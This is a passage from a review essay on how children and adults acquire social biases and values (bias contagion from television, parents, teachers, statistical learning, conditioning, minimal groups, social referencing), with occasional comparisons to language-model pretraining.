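Weisbuch and Pauker turned findings like these into a model of bias contagion. They argue that decades of measures against discrimination have reduced its blatant forms, but that people still reveal bias through their manner, and those who see it catch it. In an earlier version of the idea, *Non-Conscious Routes to Building Culture* (2008), Weisbuch and Ambady argue that people constantly read attitudes from others' behaviour with little effort, and adopt those they encounter often enough. For a bias to spread like an infection, the person who catches it must also show it to somebody else, which the 2009 experiments did not test.

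Those experiments were also statistically fragile. A p value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally treat anything below .05 as significant. The comparison of characters and the correlation with viewing both gave .047, and the two IAT experiments gave .05 and .04. A study with an 80% chance of detecting its effect would produce a value between .04 and .05 only about 3% of the time. A run of such values suggests that the samples were too small to detect the effects reliably, and small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. The last experiment was somewhat firmer, with p = .01 for responses to White faces and .03 for responses to Black faces when the researchers compared the two biased sets.

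Meyers, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Contagion Across Racial Group Boundaries*, later found a similar result with 91 Asian and Pacific Islander students. Each student watched one of two sets of 54 silent clips. In one set, White characters treated other White characters warmly and Black characters coldly, and in the other they treated both warmly. The students who saw the biased set had more pro-White IAT scores (0.28 against 0.12, p = .031), a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Some critics think a standard IAT partly measures knowledge of the culture. This version used the labels "I Like" and "I Don't Like", which may make it a better measure of people's own attitudes.

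These students belonged to neither of the racial groups in the clips, so the effect cannot be due to a wish to fit in with their own race, one of the explanations Weisbuch and Pauker proposed. Learning about the target, or simply coming to associate Black people with unpleasant scenes, would explain it better.

The 2023 study makes the effect on IAT scores more believable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The study was not an independent check, because Weisbuch and Pauker were among the researchers and the clips followed the 2009 method. Its sample was also only large enough to reliably detect effects somewhat larger than the one it found. Two other groups had reported similar effects in adults by then, which supports the basic finding.

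The evidence that viewers pass the bias on is much weaker. Before taking the IAT, each student in the 2023 study talked to a Black or White experimenter about the legal drinking age and about reverse discrimination. Judges who could not see the experimenter then rated the student's friendliness from silent video. Students who had watched the biased clips were rated slightly less friendly when discussing reverse discrimination (0.99 against 1.43 on a scale from −4 to +4, p = .056), but not when discussing the drinking age. They were less friendly towards White experimenters as well as Black ones, so they had not reproduced the bias in the clips.

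Meyers and colleagues suggest that the biased clips had taught the students to expect interracial conversations to be unfriendly. This explanation fits the results better than evaluative conditioning, in which repeated pairing with something unpleasant makes a person like the target less. Conditioning should have made students colder to Black experimenters especially. Instead, students with more pro-White IAT scores were less friendly to White experimenters (r = −0.38), and the scores were not significantly related to how students treated Black ones (r = −0.16). The difference between the two correlations was not significant, so the evidence against conditioning is at most suggestive. The researchers think conditioning might still explain the change in attitudes, while expectations about conversations explain the change in behaviour.

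### Girls who learned what other people favour

Lamer, Dvorak and colleagues (2022), in *The Transmission of Gender Stereotypes Through Televised Patterns of Nonverbal Bias*, applied the same method to gender and tested children. They took 432 clips from popular US children's programmes such as *Scooby-Doo* and *Johnny Test*. From each programme they chose a girl and a boy who fitted gender stereotypes and one of each who did not. Adults again watched silent clips in which they could not see the featured character, and rated how well other characters treated that character on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.03 for stereotypical characters and 3.79 for the rest. The stereotypical characters did not behave noticeably more warmly, so their own warmth did not explain the better treatment.

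The researchers then showed 68 girls aged six to eight one of two sets of 24 ten-second clips. In the traditional set, characters responded warmly to children who fitted the stereotype and coldly to those who did not. The other set used the same characters but reversed their responses. Afterwards, each girl said how upset her parents and the girls she knew would be if she behaved like a boy, for example by playing with boys' toys. The girls also named the emotions in photographs of children's faces, which tested how well they could read expressions.

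The effect of the clips depended on how well girls read faces (p = .029). Girls who read faces well felt more pressure to be feminine after the traditional set, but this difference was not significant (p = .078). In a preregistered study with 91 girls aged six to ten, the same difference was significant and roughly medium-sized (p = .034, d = 0.46). In both studies, girls who read faces poorly shifted slightly in the opposite direction. Neither shift was predicted or significant, but both contributed to the overall finding that the effect depended on face-reading skill.

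The clips had no detectable effect on the girls' own views. The girls said which children they would like to play with, which careers they wanted, which careers suited men and women, and which activities they enjoyed. Every estimated effect on these answers was tiny (d = 0.11 or less). The clips also had no detectable effect on which toys the girls played with, which jobs they gave to puppets, or how warm and competent they seemed in videos they made for other girls. The estimated effects on behaviour were as large as d = 0.25, so a small effect on behaviour remains possible.

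This separates knowing a value from adopting it more sharply than the Kraków experiment did. The children in Kraków could say what the man in the red shirt felt, but they had just watched him. In the study by Lamer and colleagues, girls changed their minds about their own parents and friends after seeing how television characters treated each other. The clips changed the girls' answers about what others approve of, but not their answers about what they themselves liked. Deliberate guessing is an unlikely explanation, because adults in similar experiments could not identify the pattern even when researchers offered them money.

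The null result may have a less interesting explanation. A seven-year-old has had years to discover which toys she enjoys but may never have considered whether her parents would mind if she acted like a boy, so her opinion on the second question may be easier to change. Adults can change both their view of what others think and their own preferences. In *Unspoken Cultural Influence* (Weisbuch and Ambady, 2009), women who watched television characters respond especially warmly to slim women came to think that their culture favoured slimmer women, and their own ideal of beauty also became slimmer. It is unknown whether the difference between the children's and women's results comes from age, topic or measures.

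A child may act on a value without adopting it. In the smaller study, girls who felt more pressure to be feminine spent more time with feminine toys and more often gave the puppets stereotypical jobs. In the larger one, such girls came across as less competent in their videos. The girls' own views did not predict any of these outcomes. These are correlations, and the clips changed only the pressure the girls felt, so the study does not show that changing perceived norms changes behaviour.

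If it does, tests of language models should allow for the possibility that even a model's choices may follow what it predicts people will approve of, rather than values of its own. Pretraining makes a model good at such predictions whether or not it favours the same things.

The scripts of children's programmes, which a language model can learn from, also carry a gender bias. *Syntactic and Semantic Gender Biases in the Language on Children's Television* (Vial, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 16 million words of scripts from 98 programmes made between 1960 and 2018. Words for men and boys referred more often than words for women and girls to the one acting rather than the one acted upon. This imbalance stayed about the same throughout the period.

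### Parents and children

Researchers cannot assign children to parents at random, so studies of families rely mainly on correlations. Castelli and colleagues found that preschoolers' racial attitudes correlated with their mothers' scores on an implicit measure. Pirchio, Passiatore and colleagues (2018), in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, studied children aged three to nine in Italy and found that parents' subtle ethnic prejudice predicted the children's scores on an implicit measure. We would expect both results if children learn from their parents' manner, but something else could connect the parents' scores to the children's.

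If a town treats a minority coldly, parents and children may both learn bias from it, so a mother's bias could resemble her child's even if she never showed it at home. Simons and colleagues found a stronger link with peers, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Parents and children also share genes, and studies of heredity suggest that a general tendency to prejudice is partly heritable. Some similarity would probably remain even if the child never saw the parent meet anyone from another group.

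Influence can also run from child to parent. A teenager with friends from immigrant families may change what their parents think of immigrants. *Like parent, like child?* (2015) noted that researchers had largely left this direction out, and that no study following families over time had yet supported the assumption that parents shape children's attitudes towards other groups. It therefore measured the attitudes of 507 adolescents and their parents twice, two years apart, to see whether parents' earlier attitudes predict a later change in their children's, and vice versa. This helps show the direction of influence, though both generations could still be responding to the same events.

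Some of the similarity may also come from how researchers measure it. Degner and Dalege (*The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does It?*) found that the size of the parent–child correlation varied with whether parents or children described the parents' attitudes. Children who describe both their own attitudes and their parents' may assume that their parents think as they do. The correlation also depended on whether people answered in private, on the status and size of their group, and on how closely the parent's and child's tests matched. It varied with the child's age too, but differences in how closely the tests matched accounted for that. Meeusen and Boonen (*Facilitators of intergenerational similarity in social and political attitudes*) observe that parents and children are less alike in their political attitudes than theorists first supposed, and that the resemblance varies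 from study to study.

The special role of mothers is doubtful as well. In the meta-analysis, the parent's gender made no significant difference, although Castelli and colleagues found the link only for mothers. The pooled studies covered children of all ages and many kinds of measure, so mothers could still matter more for preschoolers on implicit measures, but one study is weak evidence for that.

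Researchers who compare language models face a similar problem. A student model may share its teacher's bias because developers pretrained both on similar text. Unlike family researchers, they can train identical copies of the student, each on the outputs of a different teacher, and see whether the copies diverge.

### Teachers

A teacher is a more plausible source of bias than a stranger in a video, because children watch the same adult deal with many other children. Brey and Shutts showed in *Children use nonverbal cues from an adult to evaluate peers* (2018) that an adult's manner affects how children judge individual children. Brey and Pauker then tested in *Teachers' nonverbal behaviors influence children's stereotypic beliefs* (2019) whether a teacher's manner could create a stereotype about a group. They ran an experiment with invented groups and did not observe real classrooms.

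Researchers gave 96 children aged five to eight T-shirts in one of two colours. The children watched four interactions in which a teacher responded warmly to students in one colour and coldly to students in the other. They then saw pairs of new students, one from each group, and answered three kinds of question.

Children chose the student from the favoured group as the smarter one, even if they wore the other colour. Only children in the favoured group preferred their own group when asked whom they would like as a friend. Children's choices of a partner for schoolwork did not differ from chance.

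The children inferred ability from the teacher's warmth, and those in the unfavoured group accepted this conclusion about their own side. But they did not act on it when choosing a work partner, though a smarter partner would presumably have been useful. This is hard to explain if a child absorbs one overall feeling about a group, because that feeling should have shown up in all three answers. It makes more sense if children treat a teacher as an authority on who is clever but not on who would make a good friend. Children in the unfavoured group may also have been torn between loyalty to their colour and the teacher's signals.

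Evidence from real schools suggests that teachers' beliefs matter, but it doesn't show how those beliefs reach children. *Beyond students* (Turetsky and colleagues, 2021) cites national US data in which about 15% of teachers and non-teachers openly reported warmer attitudes towards White people than Black people, while 55% responded more positively to White faces on an implicit measure. It also describes research in Turkey on girls whose schools had assigned them to teachers at random. Girls whose teachers held stereotyped beliefs about gender roles did worse on maths and verbal tests.

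Random assignment avoids several problems of family studies. The girls inherited nothing from their teachers, and neither the girls nor their families had chosen the teachers. But the outcome measured was test scores, not the girls' attitudes towards their own gender. A teacher with traditional views might give girls less help, set them easier work or openly tell them that maths is for boys, and the data do not distinguish these explanations from a cold manner.

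### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

Recordings of television, unlike a staged video, give an estimate of how much bias children actually see, which is far less than they see in an experiment. In the clips that Lamer and colleagues selected for the traditional set, characters' treatment of girls who fitted the stereotype averaged 5.57, compared with 2.55 for girls who did not. That gap is about twelve times the 0.24 difference in the children's programmes as a whole. Lamer and colleagues argue that a small bias may add up, since the average American eight-year-old at the time watched about four hours of television a day. It may, but the experiments tested concentrated exposure, and nobody has shown that a weak pattern spread over months among thousands of contrary examples has the same effect.

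The findings on age are harder to reconcile. Lamer and colleagues point out that children do not read subtle sadness or fear as well as adults do until between seven and ten, and in their experiments only girls who were good at reading emotion picked up the intended message. The three-year-olds in the 2017 study had trouble even with exaggerated smiles and scowls. This evidence suggests that preschoolers should learn little from subtle everyday signals, yet the preschoolers Castelli and colleagues tested resembled their mothers in their racial attitudes. Perhaps mothers show their feelings more plainly at home than characters do on television, or perhaps children learn to read a familiar face long before they can read strangers' faces. The resemblance could also come from shared surroundings or inheritance rather than from the mothers' manner.

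The evidence on speech also conflicts. The Italian video experiments and the family study by Castelli and colleagues suggest that what adults say matters little to young children. But the pooled family studies did find a correlation, even though many of them relied on what parents said about themselves or what children reported about their parents. The experiments with overheard insults give some support to the idea that words matter more as children get older. The pooled studies give it little support, because the change with age disappeared once Degner and Dalege allowed for how well the tests matched.

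Researchers could test these explanations by recording how parents speak and behave around people from different groups and following their children's attitudes for several years. If the parents' manner matters most, it should predict changes in their children's attitudes better than the parents' stated opinions do. Including adoptive families would help separate what children learn at home from what they inherit. Measuring the attitudes of neighbours and classmates would show how much of the resemblance between parents and children comes from outside the family.

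## Experiments on learning from frequencies, pairings and group labels

A child could come to resemble her mother in racial attitudes in several ways, which family studies can't separate. Psychologists have examined some of them one at a time, usually with syllables, toys or cartoon characters in place of real people. Children can register how often things occur together, infer what someone likes from what that person chooses, and grow to like things that appear alongside something pleasant. They also favour groups they belong to, even when no adult has shown any bias.

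### Finding words in a stream of speech

*Statistical Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, links learning the sounds of a language to how often single things occur, and finding its words to how often things occur together.

Finding words is the plainest case of statistical learning. Speakers do not reliably pause between words, so an infant who hears "prettybaby" has to work out where one word stops. One clue is that "ty" follows "pre" more dependably than "ba" follows "ty", because many other words can come after "pretty". The transitional probability from a syllable X to a syllable Y captures this:

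P(Y | X) = frequency of XY ÷ frequency of X

In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Saffran, Aslin and Newport tested whether infants can use this clue. For two minutes, 24 infants listened to a synthetic voice repeating four invented words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order without pauses or stress. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next one, so the transitional probability was 1. Between words it was 0.33, because any of the other three words could follow.

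The researchers then played three-syllable strings, each for as long as the infant kept looking towards a light beside the loudspeaker. Infants listened to the words for 7.97 seconds on average, and to the same syllables in a new order for 8.85 seconds. Infants often attend longer to something new, so the difference suggests they recognised the words.

Another 24 infants took a harder test that compared words with strings joining the end of one word to the start of the next. The infants had heard these strings, but less often than the words. They again listened longer to the strings (7.60 seconds, against 6.77 for the words). A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic infants use, rather than the frequency of each whole string, which could also explain this result.

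Later evidence is weaker than this experiment's fame suggests. Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, found a small but significant effect among conceptual replications of the 1996 study. The effect was not significant across all studies where infants could use transitional probabilities to find words. The database entry for their analysis, *Statistical word segmentation*, lists 103 experiments with 1,546 infants. A large multi-laboratory project on a related ability, learning abstract rules, also produced results that challenge a founding study, though *ManyBabies 3* cautions that these results do not invalidate all the work built on that study.

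Isbilen and Christiansen (2022), in *Statistical Learning of Language*, add that statistical learning is not a single ability. An infant who is good at finding words may therefore be no better than others at tracking who smiles at whom.

Statistical learning is the process in this section closest to training by text prediction. A transitional probability is a next-token prediction with only one syllable of context, and both kinds of prediction can be learned from the sequence alone. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, stresses that infants learn without instruction, reinforcement or feedback. A model in pretraining does get a kind of feedback from its prediction errors, and it sees far more material than two minutes of speech.

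Neither process produces a liking by itself. The infants learned that "da" follows "bi", but nothing suggests that they came to value "bidaku".

### Inferring a preference from a choice

Frequencies are better evidence of values when they result from somebody's choices. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet called Squirrel taking five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. The box held only discs for some children, half discs and half blue flowers for others, and only 18% discs for a third group. The experimenter then laid out a disc, a flower and a third kind of toy, and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice with different toys, so guessing would give an average of 0.67 correct choices out of two.

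Squirrel took five discs every time, but the choice means more when discs are scarce. Let s be the share of discs in the box. If Squirrel has no preference and takes toys at random, the probability of five discs in a row is s⁵, ignoring the slight change in the mixture as toys leave the box. If Squirrel likes discs and always takes them, the probability is 1. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a belief, then gives:

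odds of a preference afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 ÷ s⁵)

The table applies this to the three boxes for two hypothetical children, one who initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a preference and one who thinks there is a 10% chance. The last column gives real children's choices, as reported in *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014).

| Discs in the box | Probability of five discs by chance | Odds of a preference multiply by | Belief in a preference, starting at 50% | Belief in a preference, starting at 10% | Times children chose the disc (out of 2) |
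|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.0002 | about 5,300 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 32 | 97% | 78% | 1.29 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.96 |

When the box holds only discs, Squirrel takes five discs regardless of its preference, so its choice doesn't change the odds that it prefers them. Taking five discs from either of the other two boxes is evidence of a preference, and the evidence is far stronger for the 18% box. The children chose the disc most often in the 18% condition and least often in the all-disc condition, where the rate was slightly but not significantly above chance.

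People don't always choose their favourite, so Lucas and colleagues used a rule from economics in which the probability of choosing a toy is proportional to e^u, where u is the toy's value to the chooser. If a disc is worth 2 units more to Squirrel than a flower, each pick from the 18% box produces a disc with probability 0.18e² ÷ (0.18e² + 0.82), or 0.62. The probability of five discs in a row is then 0.09, about 480 times the probability under random picking. The ratio is about 17 for the half-and-half box and 1 for the all-disc box. AI researchers use similar reasoning when they infer a reward function from behaviour.

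Toddlers draw the same kind of conclusion. In an experiment described in Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. The adult played happily with them in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when the toys were scarce. Five random draws from the 82% box would all be that kind 37% of the time. The adult's pleasure was evidently not enough on its own for the toddlers to infer a preference. A smile did influence children in the 2017 preschool videos, but there the actor scowled at someone else, which made the smile informative.

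If children reason about people as they do about toys, they should draw different conclusions from the same parental behaviour depending on who lives in their town. Suppose a child's parents invite five guests and all five are White. In a town that is 95% White, this would happen by chance 77% of the time. In a town that is half White, it would happen by chance only 3% of the time, and a child could reasonably conclude that the parents prefer White company.

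Whether children estimate probabilities at all is less certain. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* found that three- and four-year-olds chose no better than chance when they had to use the proportions in two boxes to judge which random draw was more likely to be favourable. Even in a version that did not require proportions, only 71% chose correctly. In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, however, children who could see the drawn toys inferred which jar the toys came from, much as a Bayesian model predicts. They had more trouble when they had to infer from other people's statements what those people had probably drawn.

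Children may use a simpler rule, that someone who passes over common things to get a rare one must want it. This rule gives the right answer for the 18% and all-disc boxes but no clear answer for the half-and-half box. When researchers repeated the procedure with 50 three- and four-year-olds, only those who saw the 18% box chose the target more often than chance (1.22 times out of two on average). Those who saw the half-and-half box chose it 0.63 times on average, although a fully Bayesian child would also have found that evidence persuasive.

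Text also records many of people's choices, but it often omits the options they chose from. A writer may mention whom someone married or hired without saying who else was available. A model also does not always need to separate liking from availability. "Disc" is the best guess for Squirrel's next toy from the same box in all three conditions, so the distinction improves prediction only if Squirrel later chooses from a different box.

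### Liking what appears with pleasant things

In evaluative conditioning, a person comes to like or dislike something because it is repeatedly paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. The person need not infer what anyone else wants. A child who often sees people scowl around members of a group might come to dislike the group in this way.

*Liked for their looks* (Halbeisen, Schneider and Walther, 2020) tested conditioning in 139 children aged three to six. The children saw two cartoon characters alongside positive or negative pictures, then rated those characters and some new ones. Their attitudes spread to new characters that looked like the originals, but not to characters linked to the originals only by a rule, even though the children had learned the rule.

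This fits the York experiment, in which children's preference for a face carried over only to faces that closely resembled it. It also suggests that conditioning could more easily create a bias about skin colour than one about nationality or religion. But children in the Redvale and Blackpine experiments favoured a whole group identified by its place of origin, so conditioning alone probably doesn't explain that result.

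The results were less encouraging with older children. *Children's implicit attitude acquisition* (2020) taught 280 children aged seven to eleven about two invented groups, the Longfaces and the Squarefaces. Some children heard statements such as "Longfaces are bad, Squarefaces are good", some saw group members repeatedly paired with pictures such as a puppy or a snake, and some got both. The statements changed the children's scores on an implicit measure, and adding pairings made no further difference. Pairings alone did not change the scores in any of four versions of the task, even though the researchers gave the children increasing verbal help, including telling them what they were supposed to learn.

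The children's age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Age-related changes in controllable and uncontrollable processes underlying evaluative conditioning* studied 57 children of about the same age and found initial evidence that pairings changed what the children liked partly through a process they could not control. In that study, Halbeisen and colleagues asked children to evaluate individual characters, while the Longface experiment used groups and an implicit measure. A plain statement changed the implicit measure in the Longface experiment, contrary to popular accounts, which tend to attribute hidden attitudes to pairings and openly expressed ones to statements.

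Conditioning may also require people to notice the pairings. The best-known evidence against this comes from a task in which adults watch a screen for a particular cartoon creature while one unfamiliar creature repeatedly appears beside pleasant words and pictures and another beside unpleasant ones. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues pooled 23 earlier such experiments and found a small average effect of 0.20, which fell to a non-significant 0.07 when they adjusted for unpublished failures. They then ran the task with 1,478 adults in 12 laboratories.

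Excluding people who had noticed the pairings according to the original criterion left a small effect, but using any of three other criteria eliminated it. Some researchers object that questions asked afterwards measure whether people remember the pairings, not whether they noticed them at the time. Still, the result makes conditioning a less likely explanation for the television experiments, in which viewers' IAT scores changed although similar viewers could not identify the pattern in the clips.

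A model trained to predict text also learns from pairings, such as which words tend to appear near pleasant ones, and researchers can measure these associations in text. But a picture of a puppy gives a child a pleasant feeling that might attach to the Squareface beside it, whereas the word "puppy" only changes the model's predictions of the next words. The statements that worked better on the older children are much closer to the text a language model is trained on.

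### When another person's taste becomes one's own

Conditioning changes what the learner likes, whereas a learner can infer what someone else values without adopting that value. For example, a child can conclude that Squirrel likes discs and still prefer flowers.

Very young children may not make that distinction. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which an adult tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and goldfish crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked the child for some food. Most of the children preferred the crackers. Broccoli made up 12.5% of offers among 14-month-olds and 69% among 18-month-olds. When the adult liked crackers too, children of both ages offered crackers about three-quarters of the time.

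Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children were reasoning sensibly from limited evidence. The simplest theory is that everybody likes the same things, and it works well at first for a child whose family mostly shares their tastes. A theory that gives each person separate tastes can explain almost any pattern of choices, so it must assign each pattern a low probability. A Bayesian comparison therefore favors it only once the child has seen enough disagreements that the simpler theory explains badly.

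This suggests how knowing a value could lead to adopting it. A child who takes a choice as evidence that the thing is good, and not just that the chooser likes it, has a reason to want it too. Preschoolers seem to base this judgement on how many people agree. In the project that repeated the Squirrel experiment, when one demonstrator chose a toy, children treated the choice as a personal taste. When two demonstrators chose the same toy, children expected others of the demonstrators' kind to like it. When both had picked it from a box where it was rare, children expected even a different kind of creature to like it.

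Similarity to the chooser also matters. According to Lucas and colleagues, Fawcett and Markson found that two-year-olds who shared a person's taste in toys were more likely to expect to agree with that person about new toys than about new foods.

A child may therefore attribute one relative's coldness toward certain people to that relative's odd tastes, but treat the same coldness from several adults as a fact about the people they are cold to. The Squirrel experiments did not test this with social groups, and liking a toy is much simpler than liking a person.

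### Favouring a group for belonging to it

In the cases so far, children needed some evidence that one thing was better than another. With social groups, they can form a preference without such evidence, even when adults favour neither group. According to Bigler and Liben's developmental intergroup theory, children first notice a difference between people, for example because adults keep naming it or use it to organise activities. They then begin to sort people by it. Once they see themselves as members of one category, they extend their good opinion of themselves to the rest of that category.

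Bigler and her colleagues tested parts of this theory in summer programmes lasting three to six weeks. In Patterson and Bigler's version, children aged three to five wore coloured shirts. When teachers used the colours to divide the children for activities, the children came to prefer their own colour. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011), in *Consequences of "Minimal" Group Affiliations in Children*, note that the preference was weak or absent on most measures when teachers ignored the colours, but even in that condition, Patterson and Bigler's children expected good things of their own group and thought a new child would choose to join it.

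Weeks in a classroom also give children time to get to know their own group better. A minimal-group experiment removes this familiarity, along with any rivalry or difference in status. The psychologist Henri Tajfel devised the method around 1970 as a baseline in which participants should have no reason to favour their own group, but he found that they favoured it anyway.

Dunham and colleagues gave 33 children, most of them five years old, a red or blue shirt according to which coin they found in the experimenter's hand. The children then judged photographs of unfamiliar children in red or blue shirts. On a six-point scale, they liked children in their own shirt colour more (4.3 against 3.8, d = 0.48). When sharing out coins, 58% favoured their own colour and 21% the other, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. They did not expect children in their own shirt colour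 to behave better.

The largest effect was on a child's version of the IAT (d = 1.3), though only 23 children provided usable data. The whole session took about 15 minutes. This result counts against the view, held by many theorists, that implicit measures reflect regularities people absorb slowly over years. So does a study by Gonzalez, Dunlop and Baron (2016), in which more than 800 children aged five to twelve formed new implicit associations quickly, whatever their age.

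Other evidence for minimal-group bias is less consistent. In an earlier experiment by Spielman, children drew a shape from a bag and then shared coins among cups marked with different shapes. Six-year-olds favoured their own shape only after hearing that the groups were about to compete. Dunham and colleagues suspect that the children did not realise that a shape on a cup stood for a group of people.

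In their second experiment, with 43 children, the experimenter said "someone wearing an orange shirt" instead of "the orange group". The preference for faces in the child's own colour shrank to 0.3 points and was no longer clearly significant, and the bias in sharing coins disappeared. Removing the group label may have weakened the effect, or the first experiment may have overestimated it.

A much larger study makes it more likely that the earlier experiment overestimated the effect. In *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tested 716 children aged four to six in five regions of the United States. Each child drew an orange or green token from a bag, learned that they belonged to the group of that color, and wore a matching sticker and wristband. They then rated cartoon children from both groups on a six-point scale of smiling and frowning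 faces. Although the researchers used group labels, children liked their own group only 0.31 points better (d = 0.22), less than half the effect size in Dunham and colleagues' first experiment.

Older children showed a somewhat stronger preference, perhaps because the younger ones were more likely to forget which group they were in. The bias was significant among White children (0.38 points) but not among Black children (0.21 points), though a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two. Only 94 Black children were in the analysis, so the study had little better than an even chance of detecting a bias among them as large as the one in the full sample.

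The same children also rated photographs of children of different races, and on average they slightly preferred their own race (d = 0.13). Straka and colleagues found no relationship between the strength of a child's racial bias and the strength of their bias towards their colour group, as would be expected if racial bias grew out of a general tendency to favour one's own group. The tasks were not perfectly matched, since one used cartoons of two groups and the other used photographs of four, and scores based on a handful of ratings are noisy enough to hide a weak link. Still, the result does not support the idea that own-group preference explains much of children's racial bias. Straka and colleagues suggest looking at status, contact with other groups and the messages children receive.

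Children therefore develop some bias even without a biased signal to copy, though the bias is small and adults usually contribute to it by marking out the groups. A biased signal can also counteract this bias, which may be why only the favoured children in Brey and Pauker's experiment preferred friends of their own colour.

Own-group preference can also affect what children learn next. In a third experiment, Dunham and colleagues found that children took in positive information about their own colour group more readily than positive information about the other group. Children in different groups could then hear the same stories and each remember more evidence that their own group is better. A small initial preference might grow in this way even if no one around them is prejudiced.

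Pretraining text contains group labels, as these experiments did, and a model can learn from it that writers describe "us" more warmly than "them". But during pretraining the model belongs to no team and has no good opinion of itself to extend to other members. If it reproduces a preference for one side, that preference probably comes from the people who wrote the text, whereas the children wearing orange and green stickers had nobody to copy. Pretraining also penalises the selective memory that Dunham and colleagues found, because a model that kept only the flattering sentences about one group would predict the other sentences badly.

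## Experiments on social referencing, imitation and trust

Children can register how often things occur, and which occur together, regardless of who produced them, but much of their learning depends on particular people. They check an adult's face before touching something strange, copy what adults do with objects, and believe some speakers more readily than others. A child could acquire a bias in any of these ways, though each requires more of the learner than registering frequencies and pairings.

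### Taking an adult's emotion as advice

In social referencing, a child uses another person's emotional reaction to decide how to treat something unfamiliar. The child has to notice the emotion, work out what it is about, and change their behaviour towards that thing. Working out what the emotion is about separates social referencing from catching someone's mood. A baby who is merely upset by its mother's alarm should be wary of everything nearby, while one who knows what alarmed her should avoid only that. Adults use social referencing too, but more discreetly. Walle, Reschke and Knothe suggest that an infant may push a suspicious food into a companion's face, while an adult quietly watches how other people react to it.

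Infants can tell which object an emotion is about by around their first birthday. Mumme and Fernald (2003) showed infants videos of an actor responding to an object with a positive, negative or neutral face and voice, and then let them play with the objects. Twelve-month-olds avoided an object that had drawn a negative reaction and chose other objects more often, but ten-month-olds did not. Subtler signals may have less influence. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* found that the emotional quality of a person's movements affected where infants looked but not what they handled.

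The best-known experiment on social referencing used a "visual cliff", a platform with an apparent drop safely covered by glass. Sorce, Emde, Campos and Klinnert (1985) placed twelve-month-olds on one side of a 30 cm drop while each infant's mother stood on the far side and held one facial expression.

| Mother's expression | Infants who crossed |
|---|---|
| Joy | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Interest | 11 of 15 (73%) |
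| Sadness | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Anger | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Fear | 0 of 17 |

When the researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres, nearly 75% of infants did not look to their mothers, according to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*. The infants who did look still crossed, even if their mothers seemed afraid. Infants apparently wanted advice only when they were unsure.

Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, doubt that the experiment shows this. Later work found that the highest drop a twelve-month-old crawler can manage is between 6 and 23 cm, so for most infants a 30 cm drop was plainly risky, not ambiguous. Most infants did not look at their mothers before they crossed. About 40% did not complete the experiment, perhaps because a frozen face distressed them. Of the 17 infants whose mothers looked afraid, 11 went over the edge onto the glass before they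 turned back, and would have fallen if the drop had been real.

These objections weaken the claim that infants consult their mothers and then decide. But the mothers' faces still seem to have affected whether the infants crossed, since most who saw joy did and none who saw fear did.

Experiments with an adjustable slope, which Karasik and colleagues also describe, provide better evidence about uncertainty. Eighteen-month-olds with months of walking experience followed their mothers' advice only on slopes at the limit of their ability. They walked down easy slopes even when their mothers discouraged them, and refused dangerous ones even when their mothers encouraged them. When researchers dressed them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they began to follow the advice on shallow slopes too. Twelve-month-olds who had just learned to walk set off down an impossibly steep slope on 75% of trials when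 their mothers encouraged them, and on more than half when their mothers told them not to. Karasik and colleagues then tested 30 infants on a real, adjustable drop and again found that experienced infants deferred to their mothers mainly when the drop was hard to judge.

The slippery shoes made the infants less certain, so they relied more on their mothers. If the same holds when children learn about people, a parent's coldness toward a group should influence a child most when the child knows little about that group. Weisbuch and Pauker expected this pattern in observers who take other people's reactions as evidence. The parent's coldness should have less influence on a child who already has friends in the group.

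Infants use their parents' reactions to judge people as well as places. *Exposure to Parents’ Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway* describes an experiment by de Rosnay and colleagues, who trained mothers to act socially anxious while talking to a stranger. Their infants, aged 12 to 14 months, watched and then met the stranger, and were more fearful and avoidant than after watching a relaxed conversation. The set-up closely resembles the Italian videos of an uneasy White adult talking to a Black adult, except that the anxious adult was the child's own mother and the stranger was in the room.

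This research has two limitations as evidence about bias. Of the 23 studies in *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life*, only two used strangers as the sole stimulus, while most used toys, animals or situations such as the visual cliff. Twenty-one of the 23 compared a parent's fear only with a parent's pleasure, so we cannot tell whether fear put the infants off or pleasure encouraged them. The preschool experiments that compared a warmly treated person with a coldly treated one had the same problem.

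### Behaving well while someone is watching

A child can respond to an adult's disapproval without sharing it. In an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007), 18-month-olds watched one adult do something with an object, such as pull a toy dumbbell apart. A second adult then reacted either angrily or neutrally. The toddlers were less likely to copy an action that had made the second adult angry, but only if that adult could see what they were doing.

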